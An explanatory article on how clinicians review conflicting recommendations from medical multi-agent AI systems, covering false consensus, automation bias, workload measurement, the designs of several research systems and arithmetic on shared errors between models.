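# Human review of conflicting AI clinical recommendations: effects on workload, error detection and oversight

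## What it means for AI recommendations to conflict, and why a clinician is asked to decide

Some medical AI systems have several AI models assess the same patient, each in a role such as cardiologist or pharmacist. The system then compares or merges their outputs, or has the models debate them. The models' recommendations sometimes differ, and one proposal is to show the difference to a clinician, who decides what to do. Whether this saves the clinician effort and whether it catches mistakes are separate questions.

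In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. She took an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, to lower that risk. Ten days ago a stomach ulcer bled badly enough to put her in hospital, and her doctors stopped the drug. The bleeding has since stopped. In the hospital's AI system, a cardiology agent recommends restarting the anticoagulant now, while a gastroenterology agent recommends waiting another four weeks.

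An *agent* here is an AI model with a role or task whose output feeds into a larger system. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents assess the same case and the system compares, debates or merges their outputs. A *conflict* means that two or more AI outputs about the same case cannot all be right or cannot all be followed. For example, the woman cannot both restart today and wait four weeks. *Surfacing* the conflict means showing it to her physician instead of merging the outputs into one answer, and *adjudication* is the decision the physician then makes.

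AI agents can also agree on an answer while their reasoning conflicts. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question on which three specialist agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The coordinating agent's summary treated the difference as a matter of terminology. A display that compared only the final answers would not have shown the conflict.

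### Where a conflict comes from

The same pair of recommendations can arise in different ways. Suppose the gastroenterology agent misread the record and treated the ulcer as unhealed, although a second endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) showed that it had healed. The conflict then comes from a factual error, and the physician can resolve it by opening the endoscopy report.

Suppose both agents have the record right. The evidence on the patient's situation is thin. Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation*, found ten relevant studies and no randomised trial, and note that the 2023 American guideline makes no recommendation on timing. In the two largest cohorts that reported clotting events, such events were 44% to 66% less common among patients who restarted. Pooled analyses found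 no significant rise in repeat bleeding for the newer anticoagulants as a class. But doctors may be more likely to stop the drug for good in sicker patients, which would make restarting look better than it is. Most of the studies also compared patients who restarted with patients who did not, so they offer little evidence on whether to restart at ten days or six weeks, which is what the agents disagree about. The physician will not find a mistake by either agent, however carefully she reads the chart.

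The agents may also agree on the facts and the evidence but recommend different things because they weigh the risks differently. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* cites a cohort of people aged 65 and over who went to hospital with bleeding on an anticoagulant. Over the following year, those who had resumed the drug three months after the bleed had a lower rate of thrombosis (a hazard ratio of 0.62, so about 38% lower) and a higher rate of bleeding (1.88, so nearly double). Whether to resume the drug also depends on how likely each event was to begin with, and on how bad a stroke is compared with another bleed. A patient who nursed a parent through a disabling stroke may judge that differently from one who nearly bled to death. An instruction to act as a cardiologist plausibly tilts an agent's output towards preventing strokes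 before it has processed any details of the case.

A conflict involves an error to catch only when it comes from a wrong fact. A physician who settles a conflict over uncertain evidence or over how to weigh two risks has made a decision, perhaps a good one, but has not corrected a mistake. A study that counted every resolved conflict as a caught error would therefore overstate how well the method detects errors. All three kinds of conflict look the same on the screen (restart or wait), so part of the physician's work is finding out which kind she has.

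Some errors produce no conflict. Jad Allah and colleagues found a clearly raised risk of repeat bleeding with rivaroxaban and concluded that the evidence favours another drug, apixaban, after a gut bleed. If the woman had been on rivaroxaban and both agents assumed she would go back to it, they could disagree about the date without ever considering the choice of drug. That would be a *shared error*, the same mistake made by several agents.

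### Conflicts between agents, and disagreements with the clinician

A *clinician–AI disagreement* is a difference between the clinician's own judgement and an AI output. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case similar to the invented one. A 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding has a small clot in the lung. The AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers to withhold the drug and monitor the patient closely. Pozzi and colleagues trace such disagreements to the evidence each side has, the weight each side gives it, and the values at stake. They point out that both recommendations are cautious, because giving the drug guards against harm from the clot and withholding it guards against bleeding.

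Dr Parker starts with her own view and has one AI output to accept, adapt or reject. The physician in the invented case has two conflicting outputs and perhaps no settled view yet. She cannot simply do what the AI recommends, although she can still use a rule almost as crude, such as siding with the agent whose title sounds more relevant. She may also disagree with both.

Most clinical research concerns disagreements like Dr Parker's. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 86 of which compared clinicians working with AI to clinicians working without it. Such comparisons usually involve one AI output per case. They can show whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, which matters for conflicts too, but they cannot show what clinicians do when two pieces of advice conflict.

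One reason to ask a clinician to decide is responsibility. Thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed held that the clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis or treatment, even where AI improves performance. The clinician may also have information that the system lacks. Dr Parker can see that her patient is stable and can hear that the patient is afraid of anticoagulants after a bad experience, but the data the system processes may not include any of this. Zhu and colleagues add a safety argument that mutually exclusive claims from agents should be treated as a sign of uncertainty, and that a clinician should adjudicate them before the system merges them into apparent agreement.

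The reasons for asking a physician to decide are strongest when the agents weigh risks differently, because somebody has to ask the patient which risk she fears more. They also hold when an agent has a fact wrong, if the physician has time to check the record. When the evidence is uncertain, the physician may know no more than what is in the guidelines. Her decision is still legitimate, but it is not obviously better informed than the agents' outputs.

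### Three ways to report a conflict

The system can give *one merged answer*, which takes a few seconds to read. The physician reads "restart the anticoagulant in two weeks", which neither agent recommended. If the agents differed only over the weight of the risks, this compromise may be sensible. If one of them had misread the endoscopy report, the compromise mixes a sound recommendation with a mistake. Merging can also drop the right answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which a minority reading of a scan correctly identified enlarged ventricles, but the final answer kept the majority's reading that they were normal. Zhu and colleagues call agreement among agents *false consensus* when it does not come from independent checking of the evidence. Someone who sees only a merged answer has little chance of recognising it.

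A second format is a merged answer with the dissent noted, such as "restart in two weeks, but the gastroenterology agent advised waiting four." This adds a line to read but still gives the physician a default. The note's usefulness probably depends on whether it includes a reason. In *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 22 psychiatry clinicians tried a system that showed its agents' disagreements. One clinician said that they cared little whether the agents agreed, and that the useful part was the finding an agent gave for agreeing or disagreeing.

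The system can instead show the conflicting answers side by side, each with its supporting facts and studies, and recommend neither. With no default, the physician has to choose. This format also requires the most reading.

### What supporters and critics claim

Clinicians cannot check everything, so supporters of surfacing conflicts argue that a conflict helps by marking a doubtful case that needs their attention. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, interviewed eight clinicians who had tried a system of debating agents. Seven said disagreement between agents was clinically valuable but hard to find in the long transcripts. The team then built a display that flagged the conflicts, and six of its 12 test users said the flags drew their attention to unusual findings whose importance they might have missed. Some clinicians in the study by Koh and colleagues also went back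 to the patient's data when they saw one agent disagree with the others.

All of this is self-reported, and neither study measured whether users made fewer mistakes. The argument also depends on conflicts being concentrated in cases where something is wrong, which interviews cannot establish.

Critics reply that showing disagreements to clinicians gives them more work. Strong and colleagues describe the "hidden work" in human–AI collaboration, where clinicians verify outputs, arbitrate disagreements and deal with false alarms. This can use up the time saved and add mental effort that throughput figures don't measure. Clinicians in the study by Koh and colleagues found that reviewing the agents' full deliberation during a consultation could be a substantial burden, and generally preferred to look at it before the visit. Kuai and colleagues, who favour showing disagreements, concede that clinicians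 may want only concise advice in routine cases.

Hesitation is another drawback. A physician who was about to restart the drug sees the conflict and orders another endoscopy, and her patient has no protection against stroke while she waits for it. The delay may be worth it if the conflict reflected a real error, but the patient bears that risk without any benefit if the conflict came from evidence that no test can improve.

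The critics' last objection is that when a system flags the doubtful cases, the rest start to look as if they have been checked. One participant in Koh and colleagues' study said they would probably not read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". Koh and colleagues warn against that inference because their agents all run on the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The two sides can both be right. A display might direct clinicians' attention well within the flagged cases but reduce the attention they give to the others, and the net effect would then depend on how many errors the unflagged cases contain.

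### Measuring automation bias and cognitive load

The worry about unflagged cases is about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation.

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in the advice and comparing the results with those of people who had no advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each list of medicines included one that the patient should not have. For some patients the software gave correct alerts, for some it gave none, and for some it missed the dangerous drug and flagged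 a safe one. The students had a drug reference and were told to double-check every alert. They missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. They left out the safe drug in 64% of cases when the software wrongly flagged it and 7% when there were no alerts.

The students missed a good deal unaided, so without the no-advice comparison, all their mistakes under wrong alerts would look like automation bias. Other experiments first build trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

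A careful user has to reject wrong advice (*corrective override*) and follow correct advice (*correct adherence*), and these aims are in tension. A clinician who rejects all advice scores perfectly on corrective override but may harm patients by rejecting correct advice too, so a study needs to report both measures.

*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which people fill in after the task. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (2026) explains that the questionnaire covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of how well they performed. In the original version, people rate each factor from 0 to 100, then compare the factors in pairs to show which mattered most in that task. These comparisons determine the weights for an overall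 score. Many researchers now skip the weighting and take a plain average of the ratings.

Kuai and colleagues used a seven-point version. Average mental demand was 3.83 with their conflict display and 5.42 with a plain transcript of the agents' debate. Frustration was also lower with the display, and the other four ratings did not differ significantly. But a transcript is about the most tiring way to learn what the agents concluded, so the result does not show that reviewing a display of their conflicts takes less effort than reading one merged answer.

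*Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026), a driving study, points out that self-ratings are open to bias and cannot be collected in real time without interrupting the task. Researchers therefore sometimes also measure physical signs. *A scoping review of cognitive load assessment tools* (2025), on clinicians who perform an emergency procedure for severe bleeding, suggests monitoring heart-rate variability during the procedure and giving the questionnaire afterwards. Pupil size is another option, but it is hard to interpret. In one video game experiment, pupils widened most at moderate difficulty and less when the game got harder.

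Workload figures are useful only alongside a count of the errors caught, because a physician who accepts every merged answer unread will report very little effort. Few studies of conflicts between agents provide that count, so much of the evidence comes from related situations, including arbitration and deferral. In cancer screening, *arbitration* is the further human review that settles a case on which two readings differ. *Deferral* is the passing of a case to a clinician because the system rates its own answer as unreliable.

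| Kind of evidence | What happens in it | How directly it bears on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of conflict displays (Koh and colleagues; Kuai and colleagues) | Clinicians try a display of agents' disagreements and rate it | Direct on perceived effort and attention; no count of errors caught |
| Benchmark tests (Zhu and colleagues) | Multi-agent systems answer medical questions with known answers | Direct on how conflicts arise and vanish; no clinician takes part |
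| Experiments with wrong AI advice (Lyell and colleagues) | Clinicians or medical students receive one source of advice, sometimes wrong | Indirect: measures automation bias without rival outputs |
| Experiments with conflicting AI advice | People without clinical training receive rival outputs | The right situation with the wrong people |
| Experiments with several options, a comparison or a deferral | Clinicians receive something other than a single answer | Close, though the options need not conflict |
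| Arbitration in breast screening | A further human review settles differing readings | Close: real patients, but one narrow question |
| Other clinical deployments | Clinicians respond to AI outputs and alerts in daily work | Indirect on conflicts; direct on time spent and alerts ignored |
| Law, regulation and professional positions | Public and professional bodies assign responsibility | Bears on who answers for the decision, and hardly on whether review works |

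## How medical multi-agent systems show conflicts to clinicians

Most medical multi-agent systems turn several analyses into one answer. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, in which a language model plays a series of medical specialists who consult one another. Later systems vary the steps but keep this outline. Such a system might be asked whether a 78-year-old woman whose ulcer bled should restart her anticoagulant now or wait four weeks.

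1. The model reads the question and names the specialties that bear on it, say cardiology, gastroenterology and three others. It names two more specialties to examine the answer options.
2. The model writes an analysis as each specialist. The five question specialists work without seeing one another's analyses, but the two option specialists read those analyses first. The conflict now exists in full, because the cardiology analysis favours restarting and the gastroenterology analysis favours waiting.
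3. As a "report assistant", the model condenses the analyses into one report. A conflict can disappear here. The sentence "restart once the bleeding risk is acceptable" fits both analyses and leaves out the four weeks between them.
4. All the specialists vote yes or no on the report. Those who vote no propose changes, and the model rewrites the text. This goes on until every vote is yes, for at most five rounds. The no votes and proposed changes are a second record of the conflict.
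5. As "decision maker", the model reads the question, the options and the final report, and picks one option. The votes and the original analyses are not part of its input.

In Tang and colleagues' system, AI specialist agents vote on the wording of a report, so a vague report can win every vote even if the specialists would choose different treatments for the patient. If some still vote no in the fifth round, the model rewrites the report once more and passes it on without another vote. The final report may therefore not be unanimous, although Tang and colleagues call it that.

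The procedure leaves the analyses and votes in the log, so a developer could easily show them. Tang and colleagues had no reason to, since they were testing the system on exam questions with one right answer. Even there, the later steps helped less than the early ones. On one set of questions modelled on the American licensing exam, a single model reasoning step by step scored 55%. Separate specialist analyses, written before any negotiation, raised the score to 62%. The report raised it to 65%, and the rounds of voting to 67%. These are 2023 models, and the gains may not be the same size with current ones.

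Not all dissent is worth a physician's time, though. When Tang and colleagues removed the specialist least relevant to the question, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.2%. A display that reported every objection would include those from specialists whose expertise is irrelevant to the question.

### One prescription from several specialists

A successor system works on treatment plans for patients with several diseases. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" to mean a clash between two drugs, or between a drug and another of the patient's diseases. One test case is a 76-year-old woman who takes aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. The aspirin gave her an ulcer, and the acid-suppressing drug for the ulcer is making her osteoporosis worse.

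An agent in the role of general practitioner lists clashes between treatments and assigns each to the relevant specialist agents. If the specialists disagree about how to resolve a clash, they argue for up to five rounds. Wu and colleagues chose that limit because the agents mostly repeated themselves after that. A mediator agent then ends the disagreement by summarising the arguments and proposing a consensus, and the general practitioner agent writes one revised prescription.

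The clinicians who wrote the aspirin case had accepted three plans. Wu and colleagues tested several systems, and none produced all three plans. Only systems running on one of the four language models found the preferred plan, which replaces aspirin with another drug. Wu and colleagues conclude that a good system should present all appropriate options, with reasons, and mark which it prefers. They also found that a single agent reasoning in steps did as well as a team of agents, though on only four cases.

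In their first design, each specialist agent drew up its own medication plan, and the system combined the plans. The combined plans contained unnecessary drugs, which created new clashes.

### Keeping a record of the conflict

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for planning the treatment of brain tumours. It replaces free discussion among agents with a ledger of short claims. Each claim must cite evidence in the patient's record or a guideline, and state the period for which it holds. Links in the ledger show which evidence supports a claim, which claims contradict each other, and which findings a newer result has replaced. Two contradictory claims both stay active until newer evidence replaces one, an agent narrows one, or the system defers the question.

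A critic agent then searches the ledger for contradictions, missing evidence and outdated guidelines. The agent it challenges must produce new evidence, revise the claim, lower its confidence or ask for human review. Finally, a "safety governor" rates each recommendation as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked. The chair agent that writes the summary cannot override a block. The physician receives a record of what the agents established, what remains in conflict and what information is missing, with the unresolved issues ranked by priority.

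This kind of ledger suits conflicts caused by a factual error. If the gastroenterology agent cited the first endoscopy as evidence of an unhealed ulcer, a link to the second endoscopy would show that the claim was out of date. The ledger would help less with a conflict over how to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed. The governor requires current guideline support for any treatment recommendation, and the American guideline makes no recommendation on when to restart. The governor would therefore probably hold back both recommendations and refer the case to a human, which is reasonable but gives the physician little help with the decision.

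Liu and colleagues tested the system on 360 cases against answers that experts had agreed on in advance. The full system made harmful recommendations in 3.9% of cases, against 11.7% without the governor. However, needless deferrals rose by 4.3 percentage points, and each one gives a clinician a case to work through for no benefit. When Liu and colleagues removed the ledger, agreement without supporting evidence rose from 2.5% to 7.9%. When they planted a plausible but incompatible note in the record, harmful recommendations rose to 6.7%, so the ledger did not fully contain the effect of conflicting evidence. The test compared versions of the software and did not measure whether physicians decide better when they can see the record.

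A cancer system by Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, records disagreement as numbers. Seven agents, among them an oncologist, a nurse and a patient advocate, each score seven treatment options from −1 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The system rescales the scores, weights them by each agent's stated confidence, and puts them in a table with one row per agent and one column per treatment. It then measures agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

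$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{j}(T_j-\bar{T})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Here $T_j$ is the sum of the ranks that the agents give treatment $j$, and $\bar{T}$ is the average of those sums. $S$ measures how far apart the rank sums are, and $S_{\max}$ is its largest possible value for $m$ agents and $n$ treatments. $W$ is 1 when all the agents rank the treatments identically and 0 when their rankings show no common pattern. Han and colleagues count a $W$ above 0.7 as consensus.

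That threshold can miss the conflict a physician would most want to see. Suppose four agents rank surgery first and chemotherapy second, three rank them the other way round, and all seven put the other five treatments in the same order. The rank sums are 10, 11, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49, which gives a $W$ of 0.98. The agents are split four to three on the best treatment, but the system registers near-perfect agreement because they all rank the five lower-ranked treatments identically.

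If $W$ is 0.7 or lower, the system asks the agents furthest from the average to reconsider, for up to three rounds in all. To train the policy that steers the discussion, Han and colleagues also used a reward that combines clinical quality with a bonus for agreement and a penalty for disagreement. The weighting adds to this pressure to agree, because an agent that lists three concerns about the treatments counts for about 42% as much in the final choice as an equally confident agent that lists none. Reducing an agent's influence because it is cautious seems backwards for a system meant to expose doubt.

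The agents failed to reach consensus in 10.7% of cases. Han and colleagues attribute about 35% of these failures to rare diseases with sparse or outdated guidelines, 29% to conflicting studies, 20% to ethical dilemmas such as end-of-life care, and 17% to costly or inaccessible treatments. Most of these conflicts are over thin evidence or competing values, so a physician cannot settle them by finding a mistake in the chart. The system still names the highest-scoring treatment in such cases, but it also returns the table, which a clinician could use to see which agents disagreed.

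Twelve reviewers rated the system's recommendations on 50 real cancer cases at 8.9 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for the next-best system. They judged finished outputs and did not use the table to decide between treatments. Some of the survey results are hard to interpret, since 87.5% and 79.2% of 12 people are not whole numbers.

### Showing the minority answers

*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) proposes not merging the models' answers at all. Its demonstration system sends the same case to more than 30 language models from different developers and sorts the diagnoses by how many models suggest them. A diagnosis from at least 30% of the models is "primary", one from 10% to 29% is "alternative", and anything rarer is "minority". Each diagnosis comes with notes on the models that suggested it, such as where they were developed. Using different models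 is meant to make shared errors less likely.

Abtahi and colleagues accept that no clinician has time to read the output of 30 models. They propose a default screen that shows only the consensus diagnosis and an indicator of uncertainty, where clinicians can click to see the rest. For routine cases with high agreement, the system could hide the detail. In an interview, Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi describes the aim as "accessibility when plurality matters, invisibility when it does not".

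The clinician first sees a merged answer, with a warning if agreement among the models is low. The design therefore depends on low agreement marking the cases that need a second look. The demonstration gives some reason to doubt that it does. Abtahi and colleagues ran 12 synthetic cases, each named after a disease, and in six of them the leading diagnosis was a different condition. In the case named for Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism that can cause psychiatric symptoms, 90% of the models agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder. In the sarcoidosis case, 95% agreed on heart failure.

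Some of these may not be errors. Sarcoidosis can cause heart failure, and Abtahi and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a measure of accuracy. But if a clinician needed to find the named disease, a screen that showed a simplified view at 90% agreement would have hidden the alternatives when they were needed.

The notes on each model's background may not help much either. Abtahi and colleagues suggested that models would be better at recognising diseases from their own region, but in their test on familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, the disease came up an average of 2.0 times per European model and 5.6 times per American model. They also had to infer the models' biases from their outputs, because the developers had not documented the training data in detail. A clinician who trusted a minority diagnosis because of the model's origin could therefore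 be relying on a guess.

### Clinicians try a conflict display

Kuai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on displays. Their conflict display is part of MDTRoom, a workspace for diagnosing rare diseases. Seven of the eight clinicians they interviewed beforehand had found disagreements hard to spot in a transcript. One of the seven, a cardiologist, said that dissent is obvious in a real meeting because it interrupts the conversation, whereas in the transcript the opposing view was just the next paragraph. All eight, including one veterinarian, also had trouble following which agent had reached which conclusion and from what evidence.

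MDTRoom has three panels. The first shows the patient's data, with coloured badges for the agents that used each item. An item gets a "Conflict" badge if two agents draw different diagnoses from it. The second panel shows each agent's opinion round by round and marks any changes. The third lists the conflicts, with buttons that let the clinician go to the disputed evidence, compare how the agents used it, or ask the agents to re-examine it. A clinician can also send a correction to one agent without restarting the discussion.

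Twelve participants then worked through two cases, one with MDTRoom and one with a plain transcript from the same model and agents. Kuai and colleagues varied the order and which case went with which display. Afterwards the participants filled in a seven-point version of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Lower scores mean less load for all the items below.

| Workload item | MDTRoom | Transcript | p-value |
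|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.83 | 5.42 | 0.015 |
| Frustration | 1.58 | 2.83 | 0.016 |
| Physical demand | 2.42 | 3.50 | 0.071 |
| Time pressure | 3.00 | 4.33 | 0.098 |
| Effort | 3.67 | 4.33 | 0.201 |

Self-rated performance was 4.67 with both displays. The differences in physical demand, time pressure and effort were not statistically significant, but all three favoured MDTRoom, and 12 people are too few to rule out a real effect. Participants found it much easier with MDTRoom to see why the agents disagreed and which conflicts remained open (5.58 against 3.25 out of 7). All 12 preferred MDTRoom.

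Kuai and colleagues asked each participant for a working diagnosis but don't report whether the diagnoses were right or how long they took. The closest measure is confidence, which barely differed (5.67 against 5.42, not significant). The study therefore supports the claim that a good layout makes a debate between agents less tiring to follow, but it doesn't show that people caught more errors or saved time. Participants also said they were more willing to keep exploring the discussion beyond what the task required, which could mean longer reviews in a clinic.

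The sample limits even the workload result. Participants were 20 to 46 years old, with an average age of 27, and four reported three years' experience or less. Kuai and colleagues recruited only people already familiar with the two cases. An experienced physician might find the transcript easier to skim, or have less patience with either display.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of showing conflicts. MDTRoom changed the whole interface at once, adding structured patient data, opinion cards, targeted corrections and the conflict list, and the study had no condition that showed only a merged answer. Participants rated the conflict list 6.00 out of 7 for usability, but they rated the evidence panel and the correction tool higher, at 6.25 each. Much of the relief may have come from no longer having to search through long text for lab results.

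How participants used the display is perhaps more informative than the ratings. Nine started from the highlighted data, especially items in conflict, and formed their own view before reading the agents' interpretations, which is what supporters hope for. Seven started with a preliminary diagnosis and looked up the agents that agreed or disagreed with it. This can be a sound check or a way of collecting support for a first guess.

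One participant gave an agent her own interpretation of a disputed finding. She said that this strengthened the agent's later reasoning and her confidence in the shared diagnostic process. But if an agent agrees with a clinician after she has told it her interpretation, its agreement is not an independent second opinion. MDTRoom changes a badge from "Conflict" to "Resolved" when the agents settle their disagreement in a later round, which can happen because an agent found the answer or because the clinician pushed it to agree. MDTRoom keeps the earlier rounds, so the clinician can still compare the agents' original answers with those they gave after her correction.

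### Which systems are in clinical use

MedAgents, the treatment-plan system, TumorBoard, the consensus matrix, MEDLEY and MDTRoom are research prototypes that their developers tested on exam questions, written cases or past patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the US FDA had not approved any system based on a large language model for clinical use.

Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, released in May 2025, is closer to hospital use. It runs inside Teams and helps prepare cases for tumour boards. Reports differ on how far along it was. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI orchestrator, begins with cancer care* described it as in use by cancer teams at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other centres. Microsoft wrote only that researchers and developers there were "currently exploring" it, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford taps Microsoft to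 streamline cancer case prep* reported that data scientists and developers were running the Stanford pilot. It is therefore safer to describe the system in that period as being explored than as being in use by cancer teams.

The orchestrator described by Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) in *Demo* divides the work among agents. One compiles the patient's history, others handle radiology, pathology or clinical trials, and a coordinating agent calls on those that a case needs. Clinicians can question an agent directly and trace its statements to their sources. Because the agents mostly do different jobs, they have few occasions to give conflicting recommendations, and *Demo* describes no display for conflicts. Blondeel and colleagues tested only the history agent, on the records of 71 patients, so their results don't cover conflicts between agents. The agent's summaries contained 94%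 of the important facts, including those captured only in part, which gives some indication of the time a summary might save.

The strongest report of deployment is Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action*, from November 2025, which states that Oxford University's oncology department had "built and deployed" three agents with the company. One summarises the patient's chart, one determines the stage of the cancer, and one drafts a treatment plan for the tumour board to review. The announcement gives no figures on use with patients or on errors caught. If the drafting agent relies on the staging agent's result, a wrong stage would lead to a wrong plan, and no conflict between the agents would alert the tumour board to the mistake.

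## When a conflict between AI outputs points to an error: the arithmetic

When AI agents make the same error, their outputs do not conflict, so the benefit of reviewing conflicts depends on how many of the agents' errors are shared.

Suppose two models assess the same cases. Each is wrong at rate $e$, and at rate $s$ they make the same error. Each model is then wrong on its own at rate $e-s$, so the two conflict at rate

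$$d = 2(e-s)$$

A clinician adjudicates a share $r$ of the conflicts correctly. She also catches a share $c$ of the shared errors, although the models' agreement gives her no hint of them. The error rate that remains is

$$s(1-c) + d(1-r)$$

The formula assumes that when both models are wrong they give the same wrong answer, that one model is right in every conflict, and that the clinician never overrides a correct answer the models agree on. It doesn't cover conflicts over limited evidence or over how to weigh two risks.

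### A worked example with assumed numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, two models each make 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the second model is also wrong in a tenth of the cases the first gets wrong, so they share 10 errors. Each makes another 90 alone, so their outputs conflict in 180 cases. If they share 60 errors instead, each makes only 40 alone, and 80 cases conflict. The models are equally accurate in both scenarios, but the second pair looks more reliable because it conflicts less than half as often.

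If the clinician reviews only the conflicts ($c=0$) and settles 80% of them correctly, 46 errors remain when the models' errors are independent: 10 shared errors and 36 wrongly settled conflicts. With 60 shared errors, 76 remain, because only 16 conflicts are wrongly settled but all 60 shared errors are missed. If she does no better than a coin toss ($r=0.5$), 100 errors remain in both cases, the same as with one model alone.

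An unreviewed model is too weak a baseline, though, because a clinician with a single model would also check its output. If she catches 40% of its errors, 60% remain.

| What the clinician does | Shared errors | Conflicts | $r$ | $c$ | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews one model, catches 40% of its errors | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| Reviews conflicts only | 10 | 180 | 0.8 | 0 | 46 |
| Reviews conflicts only | 60 | 80 | 0.8 | 0 | 76 |
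| Reviews everything | 60 | 80 | 0.8 | 40% | 52 |
| Reviews everything, but agreement reassures her | 60 | 80 | 0.8 | 25% | 61 |

If she is as alert to shared errors as she would be to one model's errors, showing her the conflicts prevents eight more errors than having her review one model. If seeing two models agree lowers her catch rate to 25%, the gain disappears, because the break-even rate is just under 27%. Her catch rate could also be lower because the cases both models get wrong are plausibly harder for her too.

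There is a minimum standard for adjudication too. If $c$ is the same with one model as with two, surfacing beats reviewing one model only when

$$r > \frac{1+c}{2}$$

For a clinician who catches 40% of errors unaided, a second model is therefore worth having only if the clinician settles more than 70% of conflicts correctly, however many errors the models share. This threshold is higher for clinicians who catch more errors unaided.

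Getting down to 52 errors also saves her no work, because she has to read the 920 cases on which the models agree as carefully as she would read one model's output, and settle the 80 conflicts as well. If she reads only the conflicts, she opens 80 cases instead of 1,000, but 76 errors remain instead of 60. So with 60 shared errors, surfacing conflicts can reduce errors a little or reduce work a lot, but not both. If the errors were independent, it could do both, since she would read 180 cases and leave 46 errors. Much of the case for surfacing conflicts therefore depends on how close real models' errors are to being independent.

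The assumption about overriding correct answers matters less for this comparison. If she wrongly overrode 1% of the correct answers she checked, she would add about nine errors whether she used one model or two.

### Why agents built on one model share errors

When one language model plays every specialist, as in MedAgents, a role prompt can change what the model emphasises but not what it learned in training. If the model learned something false about a drug interaction, the cardiology and gastroenterology agents share the error. They usually also read the same record, so if an endoscopy report is missing from it, neither agent has the report.

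Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured the effect with three agents that all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether a text supported a claim, over 1,950 examples. The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both agents are wrong on exactly the same examples. It was 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the expert. The agents also debated, which may account for some of the correlation.

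The roles made some difference. On one set of claims from Wikipedia, the correlation between skeptic and advocate fell to 0.29. But rewriting the role prompts had little effect on the hardest examples, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives. *MARS* (2025) also found that giving reviewer agents personas such as "conservative" or "aggressive" mostly failed to improve results and added little to the variety that the model's randomness already produced.

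In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted errors that would produce no conflict. They put 200 written radiology questions to four groups of three different models. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without reference articles and 6.5% with them. In the group of the largest models, articles raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 85.5% to 87%, but unanimous errors also rose, from 7% to 9%. The rise in unanimous errors is only four questions and may be chance, but a misleading article could mislead all three models because they received the same articles for each question.

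### How much different models help

The obvious remedy is to build the agents on different models. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested this on 2,000 Vietnamese medical exam questions. Before any discussion, three copies of one model unanimously chose a wrong answer on 14.6% of the questions, compared with 5.4% for three different models. But the different models disagreed on 60% of questions, compared with 28% for the copies, which would have given a clinician about twice as many cases to settle. The difference arose partly because one of the three models was much weaker than the others.

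Different models still share far more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests the problem may persist as models improve.

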